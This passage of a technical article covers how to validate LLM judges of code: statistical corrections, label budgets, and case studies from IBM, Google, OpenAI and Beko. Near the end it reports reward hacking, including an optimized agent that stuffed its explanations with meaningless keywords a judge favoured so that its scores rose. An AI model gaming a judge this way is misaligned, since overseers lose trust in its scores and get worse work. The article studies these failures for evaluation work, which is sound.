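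Counting contradictions also gives only a minimum number of errors. A judge that always preferred the longer program would never contradict itself, but it would be wrong every time the shorter one was better. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, the two judges whose scores correlated so poorly with people's gave 97% and 92% of the answers the same score on all three runs.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that two of 21 judges almost always repeated their verdicts but strongly favoured answers in one position. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, chose the answer in its favoured position about 69% of the time.

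Consistency also depends on how similar the answers are. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge that Feng and colleagues tested, changed its verdict on 7% of pairs when the six answers came from different models and on 25% when they all came from one model. A team that wants a judge to pick the best of several solutions by the same code model should test it on solutions like those.

### From a known order to developers' opinions

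Without human labels, test makers can rank outputs correctly only when they differ in faults that everyone recognizes. For example, a program with two inserted errors is worse than the original, and a summary that ends in garbled English is worse than one that doesn't. But many disagreements between judges and developers are about things like how much explanation to include or whether to prefer minimal code, and test makers can't rank outputs on those without first asking developers.

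Another difficulty is that the damage may be too small to affect usefulness. A developer can correct `PERFROM` in seconds and might find the damaged program just as useful as the original, but REFINE would count it as a failure if a judge rated the two equally.

A judge that does well on objective labels may not be the best match for human preferences. Norman and colleagues compared their judges on JudgeBench, which labels answers by correctness, and MT-Bench, which records experts' preferences between chatbot replies. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of 21 on preferences and 20th on correctness, while MiniMax M2.7 came 17th on preferences and 5th on correctness. Some of these differences in rank are noise, because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench were so close that small differences changed the ranking a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 took the top two places on both benchmarks. Objective labels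 may therefore be good enough to find an outstanding judge, but they are a poor guide to how the rest rank on human preferences.

IBM's researchers have since returned to human labels. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) warns of a "circular evaluation loop" in which organizations rely on unverified judges. Seven experts rated six models' explanations of 25 COBOL programs, with one expert per program. The researchers then measured how closely each judge matched the experts, using both its ranking of the six models and its average scores for them. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.76 and Llama 3 405B scored 0.74. The researchers call this high alignment, but random scores reached 0.589. The experts' own ratings, with a tenth of the grades moved by one point, reached 0.866, so both judges were only a little over halfway between random scores and these slightly altered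 ratings.

Llama 3 405B was one of REFINE's top three judges of COBOL summaries. Yet its disagreement with the experts' ranking of the six models was 0.38, closer to the 0.475 for random scores than to the 0.211 for the near-copy. The prompts may have differed, so this isn't a direct test of REFINE. The experts' ranking was also fragile. Moving a tenth of the grades by one point produces a disagreement of 0.211, so 25 programs are too few to rank six models reliably. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a judge that can order deliberately damaged summaries will also rank real models as experts do.

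Synthetic tests are still useful before a comparison with human labels because they reduce the number of judges to compare. The best of 12 judges on a small human-labelled sample may have won largely by luck, and eliminating nine of them beforehand leaves fewer that could score well by chance. The tests don't save labels, since the same human ratings can validate any number of judges.

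## From a validated judge to an estimate for unread code

Suppose a model has written 10,000 snippets, and a team wants to know what share of them developers could use. It can afford human labels for only a few hundred. The team could estimate the share from the labelled snippets alone, or it could have the judge rate the whole batch and use the labels to correct the result. If the judge is mediocre, the corrected estimate can be less accurate than the one from the labels alone.

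### What 25 snippets can show

The smallest version of the human-only approach is the spot-check of 20 to 30 random outputs that Farchi and colleagues recommend. In their experience, this takes half a day to a day for summaries or translations of simple programs. They justify the sample size by the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of large random samples roughly follow a bell curve. But that curve can still be wide. If people find 20 of 25 snippets useful, the 95% interval for the useful share of the whole batch runs from about 61% to 91%.

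Having people check 25 snippets is enough to catch a large drop in usefulness. If an update cut the useful share from 80% to 30%, the chance of finding at least 15 useful snippets among the 25 would be well under 1%. Comparing two models takes far more snippets. If one model's code is useful 80% of the time and another's 70%, and people check 25 snippets from each, the worse model will do at least as well as the better one about a quarter of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about 290 snippets from each model.

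A random sample of 300 snippets gives a margin of error of at most about 6 percentage points, whether the batch contains 10,000 snippets or a million. At the IBM team's pace, one person would need 6 to 12 working days to label the 300.

### Working backwards from the judge's errors

A judge can agree with people on most items and still misestimate the share of a batch that is useful. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 85% agreement can overstate or understate that share by up to 15 percentage points, because its mistakes may all go the same way. Without further information, such a judge can reliably rank two models only if their true shares differ by more than 30 points.

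If the team knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it can undo their effect on the total. Let θ be the share of snippets that people would find useful. The judge accepts some of the useful code (its sensitivity) and some of the useless code (1 − specificity), so

judged share = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (judged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

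*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is.

The judge in the earlier example of 100 snippets had a sensitivity of 0.925 and a specificity of 0.50. If it calls 70% of the new batch useful, the corrected share is 0.20 / 0.425, or about 47%. At that share, the judge would accept about 43.5 of the 47 useful snippets in every 100 and 26.5 of the 53 useless ones, for a total of about 70.

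The judge's raw figure is therefore 23 points too high. On the validation sample, where 80% of the code was useful, it was only 4 points too high. This judge overestimates the share of useful code when the true share is below 87% and underestimates it when the true share is above 87%. It also understates the differences between models. Judged shares of 70% and 74% correspond to true shares of 47% and 56%.

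### Twenty useless snippets are not enough

The weak point of this calculation is the specificity, because it is estimated from only 20 snippets that people rejected. The judge rejected 10 of them, so its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The corrected share would be 0% if the specificity were 30% and 64% if it were 70%.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the combined uncertainty. Write Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and p for the judged share of n snippets. If people accepted m₁ snippets in the validation sample and rejected m₀, then

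variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

In the example, the term with Sp accounts for 94% of the variance. The term with n is tiny, so having the judge rate another million snippets would not help. With Lee and colleagues' small-sample adjustments, the 95% interval runs from 17% to 71%. If people had labelled 100 random snippets from the new batch and ignored the judge, the margin would have been about 10 points either way.

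The correction beats human labels alone only when the judge is accurate enough. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. Just above that level, the correction does better only when close to half of the code is useful. At 90%, it does better when the useful share is between 17% and 83%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' replies. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. With a weaker judge, the correction is useful mainly when a team has old labels and can't get new ones.

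Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the interval to less than 10 points. That example is unusually favourable because its corrected share is 0%, which cuts off the half of the interval that would fall below zero. With the same judge and a judged share of 50% instead of 30%, the formula gives a width of about 21 points.

A better mix of validation labels helps more than a larger number of them. In the first example, using 68 useless and 32 useful snippets instead of 20 and 80 would cut the margin from 28 points to 18, still with 100 labels. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about 10 of each kind, then using the judge's error rates on those to decide how many more of each to collect. But nobody knows which snippets are useless until someone has labelled them. A team could look for useless snippets among those that failed their tests, but these may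 be easier to reject than other useless code. It should not look among the snippets the judge rejected, because this would make the judge's specificity seem higher than it is.

### When the new code is different

The correction still works if the new batch contains a different share of useful code than the validation sample, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. But these can change. In the earlier example of subtle bugs, a judge's specificity fell from 78% to 42% when a better model wrote the code. If 80% of the new code is useful and sensitivity stays at 0.925, that judge will label 86% of it useful. Correcting with the old specificity will raise the estimate to 90%, which is further from the true 80% than the uncorrected figure.

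The danger is greater when a team compares two models and borrows one set of error rates for both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, rated it 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both results with the same error rates widened this estimated deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points, so the wrong answer also looked certain.

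The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by this number, so a small value magnifies any error in the rates. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval for the difference then ran from Gemma being 64 points worse than Qwen to 53 points better. Fiedler recommends reporting the number for each model, with an interval, and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models. Finding no clear difference between models does not guarantee that a shared correction is accurate. On mathematics questions, the two models' values were not clearly different, but the shared correction still found a gap of 9 points between models that were practically equal.

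Another shortcut is to adjust for a known judge bias, such as a preference for long answers, without collecting labels, but this can make the judge less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried it on summaries with human quality scores. People's scores also rose with length (a correlation of 0.79), so removing the judge's preference for length made it worse at finding the best summaries. The same adjustment helped on LLMBar, a benchmark where length was no sign of quality. People may or may not find code with long comments more useful, and only human labels can show which.

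### Labelling part of the batch itself

The safest way to deal with new code is to label a random part of it. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, then combines those labels with the judge's ratings:

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled snippets + average of (human label − judge's rating) on the labelled ones

The second average measures how far off the judge is on this batch, so the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor. The method also works directly with grades from 0 to 4, whereas the formula for θ requires yes-or-no labels.

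Suppose people label 300 random snippets from the 10,000:

| | Judge: useful | Judge: not useful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: useful | 134 | 10 | 144 |
| People: not useful | 82 | 74 | 156 |
| Total | 216 | 84 | 300 |

In the labelled sample, people rate 48% of snippets useful and the judge rates 72% useful, which is 24 points higher. The judge rates 70% of the other 9,700 snippets useful, so the estimate for those is 70 − 24 = 46%. Subtracting from 70% rather than 72% accounts for the labelled sample having, by chance, slightly more code that the judge rates useful.

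But the estimate has a margin of error of 5.7 points, the same as the 48% estimate from human ratings alone. The judge did not improve precision, because random variation in its mistakes adds as much uncertainty as its ratings remove.

Dorner and colleagues describe the remedy, which is to mix the two estimates:

mixed estimate = λ × (estimate with the judge) + (1 − λ) × (people's average)

The best λ depends mostly on how closely the judge's ratings follow people's. Here the best λ is about 0.49, which gives a mixed estimate of 47% with a margin of 5.1 points. Reaching that margin without the judge would take about 374 labels instead of 300.

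With the best λ and plenty of unread code, using a judge multiplies the number of labels needed by 1 − r², where r is the Pearson correlation between the judge's ratings and the human labels. In the example, r is 0.45. The table shows how many labelled snippets, used with a judge, would match the precision of 300 labelled snippets without one.

| Correlation between judge and people | Labelled snippets needed |
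|---|---|
| 0.3 | 273 |
| 0.5 | 225 |
| 0.7 | 153 |
| 0.8 | 108 |
| 0.9 | 57 |

In Wang and colleagues' study, the best judge of functions had a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, which would save nearly half the labels. But the saving depends on the correlation within the batch, and both will probably be lower if one strong model wrote all the code.

Prediction-powered inference loses its main advantage when the labels come from outside the new batch. In the older validation sample of 100 snippets, people rated 80% useful and the judge rated 84% useful, a difference of −4 points. Adding that difference to the judge's 70% for the new batch would give 66%. But if the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed, the correct estimate is 47%, which comes from the Rogan–Gladen formula. Prediction-powered inference therefore suits a team that can label snippets from the new batch,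 while the Rogan–Gladen formula suits a team that can't but has good reason to think the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

### Why a weaker judge can at most halve the work

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no debiasing method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however much unread code the judge rates. When the labels measure usefulness, the judge's accuracy is how often it matches people's labels, and the model's accuracy is how often people find its code useful.

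For example, suppose 90 of 100 snippets are useful and the judge makes 10 mistakes. The judge would help most if it rejected all 10 useless snippets and also 10 useful ones, even though half of its rejections would be wrong. Its correlation with people would be 0.67, and each human label would be as informative as 1.8 labels without the judge. If it instead accepted five useless snippets and rejected five useful ones, the correlation would be only 0.44, and each label would be as informative as about 1.25.

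The proof covers yes-or-no labels and verdicts, and a slightly weaker version allows the judge to give finer scores. The proof doesn't cover a strong judge rating a weak model's code. In experiments on the MMLU and MT-Bench benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

When 95% of a model's code is useful, even a judge that matches people 93% of the time can at most halve the number of snippets people need to label. That is still worthwhile. With three ratings per snippet, at the $4 per rating that Dibia and colleagues paid, labelling 150 snippets instead of 300 saves $1,800.

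### Which snippets people should read

A random sample is equally likely to include any snippet, although the judge is more reliable on some than on others. If the team could tell which snippets the judge is less reliable on, it could have people rate mostly those.

Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, tested two signals for this. They gave six language models ten labelling tasks that people had already done for five earlier studies. One task was to say whether a variable's name fits its value (`name` would be a confusing name for a variable that holds 2.5). On this task, people agreed with each other at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.52 and with the three strongest models at 0.49. When the task was to decide whether a code change had dealt with a static-analysis warning, people agreed with each other at 0.80 but with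 the models at only 0.15.

The first signal is agreement between models, which a team can measure before anyone labels anything. The three strongest models agreed with each other at 0.66 on variable names and 0.12 on the warnings. Across the ten tasks, the models tended to agree more with people where they agreed more with each other (rank correlation 0.65). Ahmed and colleagues suggest 0.5 as the minimum agreement between models for letting a model replace one human rating per item. That threshold is rough because it rests on only ten tasks, several from the same dataset. It also failed badly on one task, rating how concise a summary is, where the models agreed with each other at 0.74 but with people at only 0.21, although people hardly agreed with each other either (0.24).

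The second signal is a model's confidence in its answer to each item, measured by the probability it assigns to that answer. In a task where three people rated how similar two summaries were, GPT-4 could replace one of the three ratings on the half of the items where it was most confident without a significant change in agreement. But GPT-4 sometimes contradicted the majority of people even in the 10% of answers where it was most confident, so confidence is a better reason to reduce the number of human ratings than to eliminate them.

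Ahmed and colleagues conclude that a model could safely replace one person on seven of the ten tasks. This test is weak for variable names because each item had 11 human ratings. Replacing one affects only 10 of the 55 pairs of raters, so even a poor substitute might not change overall agreement much. Jones, in *Reducing human effort in rating software*, reports that Christoph Treude, who took part in the study, has seen people over-interpret it as support for replacing human raters altogether. Ahmed and colleagues warn that replacing more than one person can inflate agreement, because models agree so well with each other.

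More recent work uses disagreement between models to decide what experts should read. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, studied transcripts of mathematics lessons, in which each thing a tutor said needed one of 30 labels. Six models from different companies labelled 6,595 of these remarks using an early version of two experts' guidelines. The researchers scored the disagreement on each remark as

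D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ 6

where p is the share of the six models that chose a given label. D is 0 if all six agree and 1 if all six differ. With yes-or-no labels it can't go above 0.39, the value for a three-three split, so a team rating usefulness could simply count votes.

The two experts each labelled 60 contested remarks and gave their reasons, which took about three hours. GPT-5.6 Sol then used their answers to rewrite the guidelines. On 4,032 other remarks, the models' combined labels matched the experts' 53.4% of the time with the early guidelines and 64.9% with the rewritten ones. Agreement was only 57.8% with the experts' own final guidelines, which they had developed over six months of meetings. When the experts instead checked and edited a model's proposed changes, agreement was 53.7% or lower.

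The three hours exclude the six months the experts had already spent on the same kind of material. The study also covers only one project, which did not involve code. Still, the result suggests that a developer with an hour to work on a judge of usefulness should spend it labelling disputed snippets and explaining the labels, rather than proofreading the judge's prompt.

Contested snippets are good for improving a judge but bad for estimating its overall error, unless the team weights them properly. Suppose several models disagree about 2,000 of the 10,000 snippets, and people label 150 of these and 150 of the other 8,000. On the contested snippets, people's labels average 40 points below the judge's. On the others, they average 5 points below. Simply averaging all 300 differences gives −22.5 points and turns the judge's 70% into 47.5%. But contested snippets are only a fifth of the batch,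 so the right correction is

0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × (−5) = −12 points

and the estimate is 58%. If the judge is wrong on half of the contested snippets and 7% of the others, this design has a margin of error of about 3.9 points, compared with 4.4 for 300 snippets chosen at random. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies the same idea to a method based on the judge's error rates, with separate groups for outputs on which the judge performs differently.

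The gain is modest, and it depends on the 150 uncontested snippets, because a team that labels only disputed code won't find the mistakes that all the models share.

### When to validate again

A judge's measured error rates are specific to that judge, the code model and the kind of task. If any of these changes, the team has to check the rates again, but it doesn't always need new labels.

| What changed | What the team can keep | What it needs |
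|---|---|---|
| The judge or its prompt | The labelled snippets | New ratings from the judge on those snippets |
| The model that writes the code | The guidelines | Human labels for a random sample of the new model's code |
| The kind of task | Possibly the labellers | A new definition of usefulness, then new labels |

A new judge is the easiest change to deal with. As Fiedler points out, the team can run it on the existing labelled snippets and recalculate its errors without collecting more labels. Companies sometimes update models without changing their names, so it makes sense to repeat this regularly even when nothing seems to have changed. The team can't reuse the same snippets indefinitely, though, because a prompt chosen for its score on them needs to be tested on newly labelled ones.

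A new code model needs new labels because its mistakes may be harder for the judge to recognize. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers to mathematics problems from weaker, mostly older models, then tested them on answers from stronger ones. All nine combinations of judge and training method became less accurate, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on the stronger models' answers instead improved all nine, by up to 7.6 points. The judges also did worse on problems they had not seen in training. These judges were small and trained for the purpose, so a large general model with a prompt may lose less accuracy. But a drop of a few points is enough to make a comparison between two similar code models unreliable.

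The biggest change is a new kind of task. The models that Ahmed and colleagues tested agreed with people at 0.77 on whether two functions have the same goal but at 0.15 on the static-analysis warnings, although both tasks involve reading code. Validating a judge on one task therefore doesn't show how well it will do on the other. Usefulness may also mean something different in the new task, as it does between writing code and summarizing it, so the labellers need new guidelines before they start.

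IBM's spot-check is a reasonable way to detect possible problems between these larger checks. A team that labels 25 random snippets every month, records the judge's rating of each, and keeps the same judge and code model will have 300 labelled snippets after a year. That is enough for a useful estimate, though few teams now keep the same code model that long.

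## Judges at work in code review, migration and training

Companies usually use an LLM judge's verdicts to make decisions, such as which patches count as fixes or which comments a developer has to read. The human feedback behind those verdicts ranges from careful labels to thumbs-up clicks.

| Use | What the judge sees | What its verdict decides | Human signal used as a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating COBOL to Java at IBM | The COBOL, the Java and a map between their variables | How versions of the translator compare, and which translations people examine | Experts' scores and reasons |
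| Repairing bugs at Google | The bug, the patch and a list of requirements | Whether a patch that passes its test counts as valid | Three developers' verdicts |
| Reviewing pull requests at OpenAI | The whole repository, with the ability to run code | Which comments the author receives | Whether authors changed the code, and their reactions |
| Evaluating a review bot at Beko | The edits and the bot's comment | Whether the comment counts as useful | Whether developers marked the comment "fixed" |
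| Comparing review tools on a benchmark | A known bug's description and a comment, but not the code | Whether the comment finds the bug, makes another valid point or is noise | Three experts' labels |

### IBM: checkers for the details, a judge for the whole

*Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, 2025) describes how IBM evaluates the translator in its coding assistant for mainframes. The translator turns one block of COBOL at a time into one Java method. A single method can't run alone, and complete programs rarely work yet. If each of ten methods has a 90% chance of being right, the whole program has about a 35% chance.

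IBM therefore relies mainly on checkers, programs that look for definite faults. Some check that the output isn't empty or endlessly repetitive and that the Java parses. Others check that the Java reads and writes the same variables as the COBOL, calls the corresponding methods, and makes the same database and transaction calls in the same order. These checkers are precise, but they can miss errors. For example, reversing the condition in an `if` statement would leave every variable and call in place.

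The judge rates each translation from 1 to 7. The scale comes close to measuring usefulness, because a 5 means a developer could fix the errors with minimal effort and a 3 means the fixes would take major effort.

Froimovich and colleagues planted three faults in one translation to show how the two methods combine. The checkers caught a wrong variable and a wrong value in the command that aborts the program, but missed a wrong exception type. Of the three faults, the judge caught only the wrong exception type. It also rated the faulty abort command as equivalent to the original, reported a problem that didn't exist, and gave the translation a 5.

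For human validation, experts scored a subset of translations and explained their scores. The team then adjusted the prompt to bring the judge's scores and reasons closer to the experts', for instance by telling it not to penalize a missing EXIT statement. The team also used sets of translations of decreasing quality, the method behind REFINE. Froimovich and colleagues give no figure for the judge's agreement with the experts, so readers can't tell how far to trust an average score.

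Some of those averages may also be based on very few examples. The judge's scores averaged 5.04 for translations containing COBOL's ADD statement and 2 for those containing CALL. In the paper's example coverage report, ADD appears nearly 100 times and CALL once.

A safer use of the scores is to help decide what people should review. When the judge and the checkers ranked two translators differently, a manager could ask a technical lead to investigate, starting with translations that scored well despite errors the checkers had found.

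### Google: a separate rubric for every bug

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, first measured how well people at Google agree on whether a patch is valid. Three of the researchers each wrote their own list of requirements for a valid fix, then rated 52 patches. The patches were for bugs found by sanitizers, tools that detect memory and threading errors, and all had passed the test that exposed the bug. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.31.

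Agreement depended more on the list than on the rater. When a rater judged the patches again with a colleague's list, the two sets of verdicts agreed at only 0.35 to 0.49, while two people using the same list agreed at 0.53 to 0.84.

Google therefore has developers edit the judge's rubrics. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts one for each bug from the bug report and the engineers' fix. One developer edits the draft and records the reasons, and a second checks the edits. They changed 44 of 50 drafts, mostly by deleting text. In 31 drafts they removed unnecessary requirements, such as extra tests or minimal changes. In ten they loosened requirements that only a near-copy of the known fix could meet, and in nine they corrected errors, such as a wrong diagnosis of the bug.

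The judge, also Gemini 2.5 Pro, then rated 115 patches for 48 bugs. Three people rated the same patches with the edited rubrics and settled their differences by discussion.

| What the judge received | Kappa with people | Share of valid patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric edited by developers | 0.57 | 93% |
| Unedited draft | 0.38 | 66% |
| Rubric drafted without a template | 0.29 | 82% |
| The engineers' fix, without a rubric | 0.39 | 84% |

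Kappa with the edited rubric was 0.75 on the 81 patches where all three raters had agreed from the start. The raters had disagreed about 14 of the 22 invalid patches that the judge accepted.

The judge wrongly rejected only 3 of 44 valid patches but accepted 22 of 71 invalid ones. Developers could safely skip most of the patches it rejected, but they would still have to read the ones it accepted.

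The imbalance matters more when the verdicts are combined into a statistic. Shi and colleagues ran the judge on all 504 patches that had passed their tests, and it accepted 57%. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the error rates from the 115 patches, lowers this to about 41%. The judge also accepted at least one of 20 attempts for 80% of the bugs. That figure is probably too high as well, because one mistaken approval is enough to count a bug as fixed.

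The raters and the judge used the same rubrics, so a requirement missing from a rubric could mislead both. The method also needs an existing fix from which to draft the rubric, so it is better suited to evaluating a repair tool than to approving patches for new bugs.

### OpenAI: fewer comments, more of them right

OpenAI's code reviewer writes comments on a pull request instead of giving it a score. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that the tool reviews every pull request within the company. GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had the whole repository and could run code than when it saw little more than the edits. Training it specifically for review helped further.

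OpenAI chose precision (the share of comments that are right) over recall (the share of problems found), because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. A comment should maximize

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

where P is a probability and C a cost. Suppose a correct comment saves 30 minutes, checking any comment takes five, and a false alarm costs another ten. The comment is then worth making if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. If a missed bug would cost a day, a much less certain comment would be worth making.

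Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. By October 2025, the reviewer was also handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive.

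These signals measure the quality of the comments, not the code. A comment that leads to a change usually means that the code wasn't ready, so a high rate of such comments reflects well on the reviewer but is weak evidence of the code's overall quality. A pull request without comments produces no signal, although it may contain a bug that the reviewer missed. Reactions also come only from developers who choose to click. In *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, GitHub describes using similar signals, including surveys and thumbs-up or thumbs-down reactions, to improve its own reviewer's comments.

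Even experts can misjudge review comments. In a talk about the OpenAI system, Trębacz said that experienced engineers hired to evaluate comments found it hard to tell whether comments on code they hadn't written were correct. Trębacz had also dismissed comments on their own code, then found after an hour of investigation that the reviewer was right. Another worry was that developers had started to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe to deploy.

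According to 龙's *Codex主管Tibo*, Codex head Tibo Sottiaux told a podcast that OpenAI requires an automated security scan of every pull request and that a security flag blocks the merge. False alarms do more harm there than in advisory reviews, because developers can't ignore them.

By July 2026, OpenAI was seeing more than twice as many pull requests a week as in the last quarter of 2025. It had also tested giving the reviewer written rules for particular parts of the codebase. Daniel Vaughan's *Custom Code Review Rules in AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that the share of project-specific problems found rose from 58% to 98% with these rules. As with Google's rubrics, the model did better once people wrote down what they knew. Whether the 98% carries over to new code depends on how well the rules anticipate problems reviewers haven't seen yet.

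### What "fixed" means to a busy developer

At Beko, a maker of home appliances, developers must give every comment from the review bot a status before merging. In *Understanding the Limits of Automated Evaluation for Code Review Bots in Practice*, Karakaya, Torun and colleagues (2026) collected 2,604 comments that developers had marked "fixed" (67%) or "won't fix" (33%). They treated "fixed" as useful and had three models predict the labels, using several prompts.

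The models agreed with developers on 44% to 62% of comments, less than the 67% they would have reached by calling every comment useful. With the best-scoring type of prompt, the correlation between verdicts and labels was between −0.06 and 0.01, so the models essentially could not predict which comments developers would fix.

Karakaya and colleagues found higher agreement when models graded usefulness from 0 to 4 than when they answered yes or no, and suggest that grades handle borderline cases better. A simpler explanation is the cut-off, which counted any grade above 0 as useful, even though a 1 meant generic advice of limited impact. GPT-4.1 mini's published precision and recall imply that it rated about 91% of comments useful under this rule. Because two thirds of comments were marked "fixed", agreement rises when a judge rates more comments useful, even if it is no better at picking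 the right ones.

The labels are also imperfect measures of whether a suggestion was useful. A director of software engineering at Beko explained in an interview that developers may choose "won't fix" very quickly because they need to get a change into production. They may also know that other code already prevents the problem, or have decided to live with a rare failure. The judge had only the pull request's title, description and edits, so it couldn't account for these reasons. Developers may also accept a trivial suggestion because applying it can be quicker than arguing about it.

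A correlation near zero could therefore mean either that the models misjudged the comments or that the developers' actions had little to do with usefulness. Beko could find out by asking developers to reread a few hundred of these comments without a deadline and rate them again.

### CR-Bench-v2: experts sort the comments

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used direct labels instead. Their main test set contains 174 past pull requests that each introduced a known bug. Review tools comment on the pull requests, and a judge labels each comment as identifying the known bug, making another valid point or being noise. To check the judge, three experts sorted 60 comments from one tool.

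Pairs of experts gave the same label to between 48% and 75% of comments. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the experts' majority label on 71.7% of comments and the expert it agreed with most on 72%. Both figures are near the top of the range for pairs of experts, although a majority label is easier to match than one person's.

Other figures in the paper allow a fairer comparison. The judge matched all three experts on 28.3% of comments, at least two on 71.7% and at least one on 71.7%. The mean of these three shares, 57%, is the judge's average agreement with an individual expert. Given the range for pairs of experts, their average agreement with each other must be between 57% and 66%. The judge therefore agreed with the experts at most about as often as they agreed with each other, and possibly much less often.

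Pereira and colleagues also ran the alternative annotator test and concluded that the judge could replace an expert. It beat two of the three experts with an allowance of 0.3, but none with an allowance of 0.2 or less. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for trusted experts, so the judge failed by that standard.

The results depended heavily on the choice of judge. Of the same comments by GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.4 rated 95.5% useful, Claude Sonnet 4.5 74.8% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 36.6%. The prompt probably contributed to this spread, because it gave the judge a description of the known bug and the names of the files in the fix, but not the code under review. The judge could recognize a comment about the known bug but could not check whether any other complaint was true. The judges agreed much better on which tools were stronger, so Pereira and colleagues recommend comparing tools only under the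 same judge.

The results also show that a tool can miss most bugs even when most of its comments are rated useful. On average, the three judges rated 78% of the comments by Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool, as useful, but the tool found only 8% of the known bugs. Developers might still give such a tool plenty of thumbs-up.

### When the judge's score becomes the target

In all these systems, the judge rates existing work. But when a team uses the scores to select code or train a model, it favors the highest-scoring code, which is also the code the judge is most likely to have overrated.

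Suppose several solutions vary in quality with a standard deviation σ_q, and the judge's errors are independent with a standard deviation σ_e. If both follow a bell curve, then on average

quality advantage of the chosen solution = score advantage × σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

Suppose code quality and the judge's error each have a standard deviation of 0.8 points on a 0–4 scale, and the judge has no overall bias. Its scores then correlate with quality at 0.71, which is better than many judges of code manage. If developers see only the highest-scoring of ten solutions, that solution will typically score about 1.74 points above average, ignoring the limits of the scale. Its quality will be only 0.87 points above average, so selection still helps, but the judge overrates the code developers see by the other 0.87 points. A validation sample of unselected code would not show this bias, because the judge's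 errors average zero there.

A judge's errors can do more damage in training than in selection, because training changes what the model writes, while selection only picks from code it would have written anyway. If the judge rewards a trait that doesn't make code more useful, the model can learn to produce it every time.

*CodeUltraFeedback* (2024) collected 10,000 programming instructions with four answers each, and had GPT-3.5 rank the answers on five coding preferences. Training on these rankings made CodeLlama-7B-Instruct follow such preferences better than some larger models did. It also raised the model's score on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval. That score comes from running tests and doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but it measures only functional correctness.

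Human checks can also support an automated quality score. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) describes training small models with a reward that included such a score from a code analyser. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has a model write several answers to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. To check for reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing better work, people compared 159 pairs of solutions from models trained with and without the quality score. They preferred the solution from the model trained with it 78.6% of the time. The analyser applies fixed rules, so an LLM judge might not do as well.

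*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that automatically improved an agent's prompt, with one judge scoring the agent's written reasons. The program detected that the judge favoured certain keywords, so it had the agent open every explanation with meaningless boilerplate full of them, and scores rose. This judge scored explanations rather than generated code, but a code judge that favours particular comments or function names could be exploited in the same way.

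Tuning the judge carries a similar risk. In the same project, a judge reached 80% agreement with human labels on the 15 code directories used to tune its prompt, but 51.9% on the full set of 54. If the 54 include those 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

### A high score for code that doesn't parse

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) reports a case in which a judge missed severe damage to code. The paper examines two models trained from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, one with rewards from a judge and the other with rewards from tests. In the original evaluation, under 1% of each model's answers were invalid Python. When Fetanat used the released models to generate new answers to the same 421 problems, 67% of the judge-trained model's answers were invalid, usually because of a misplaced closing bracket.

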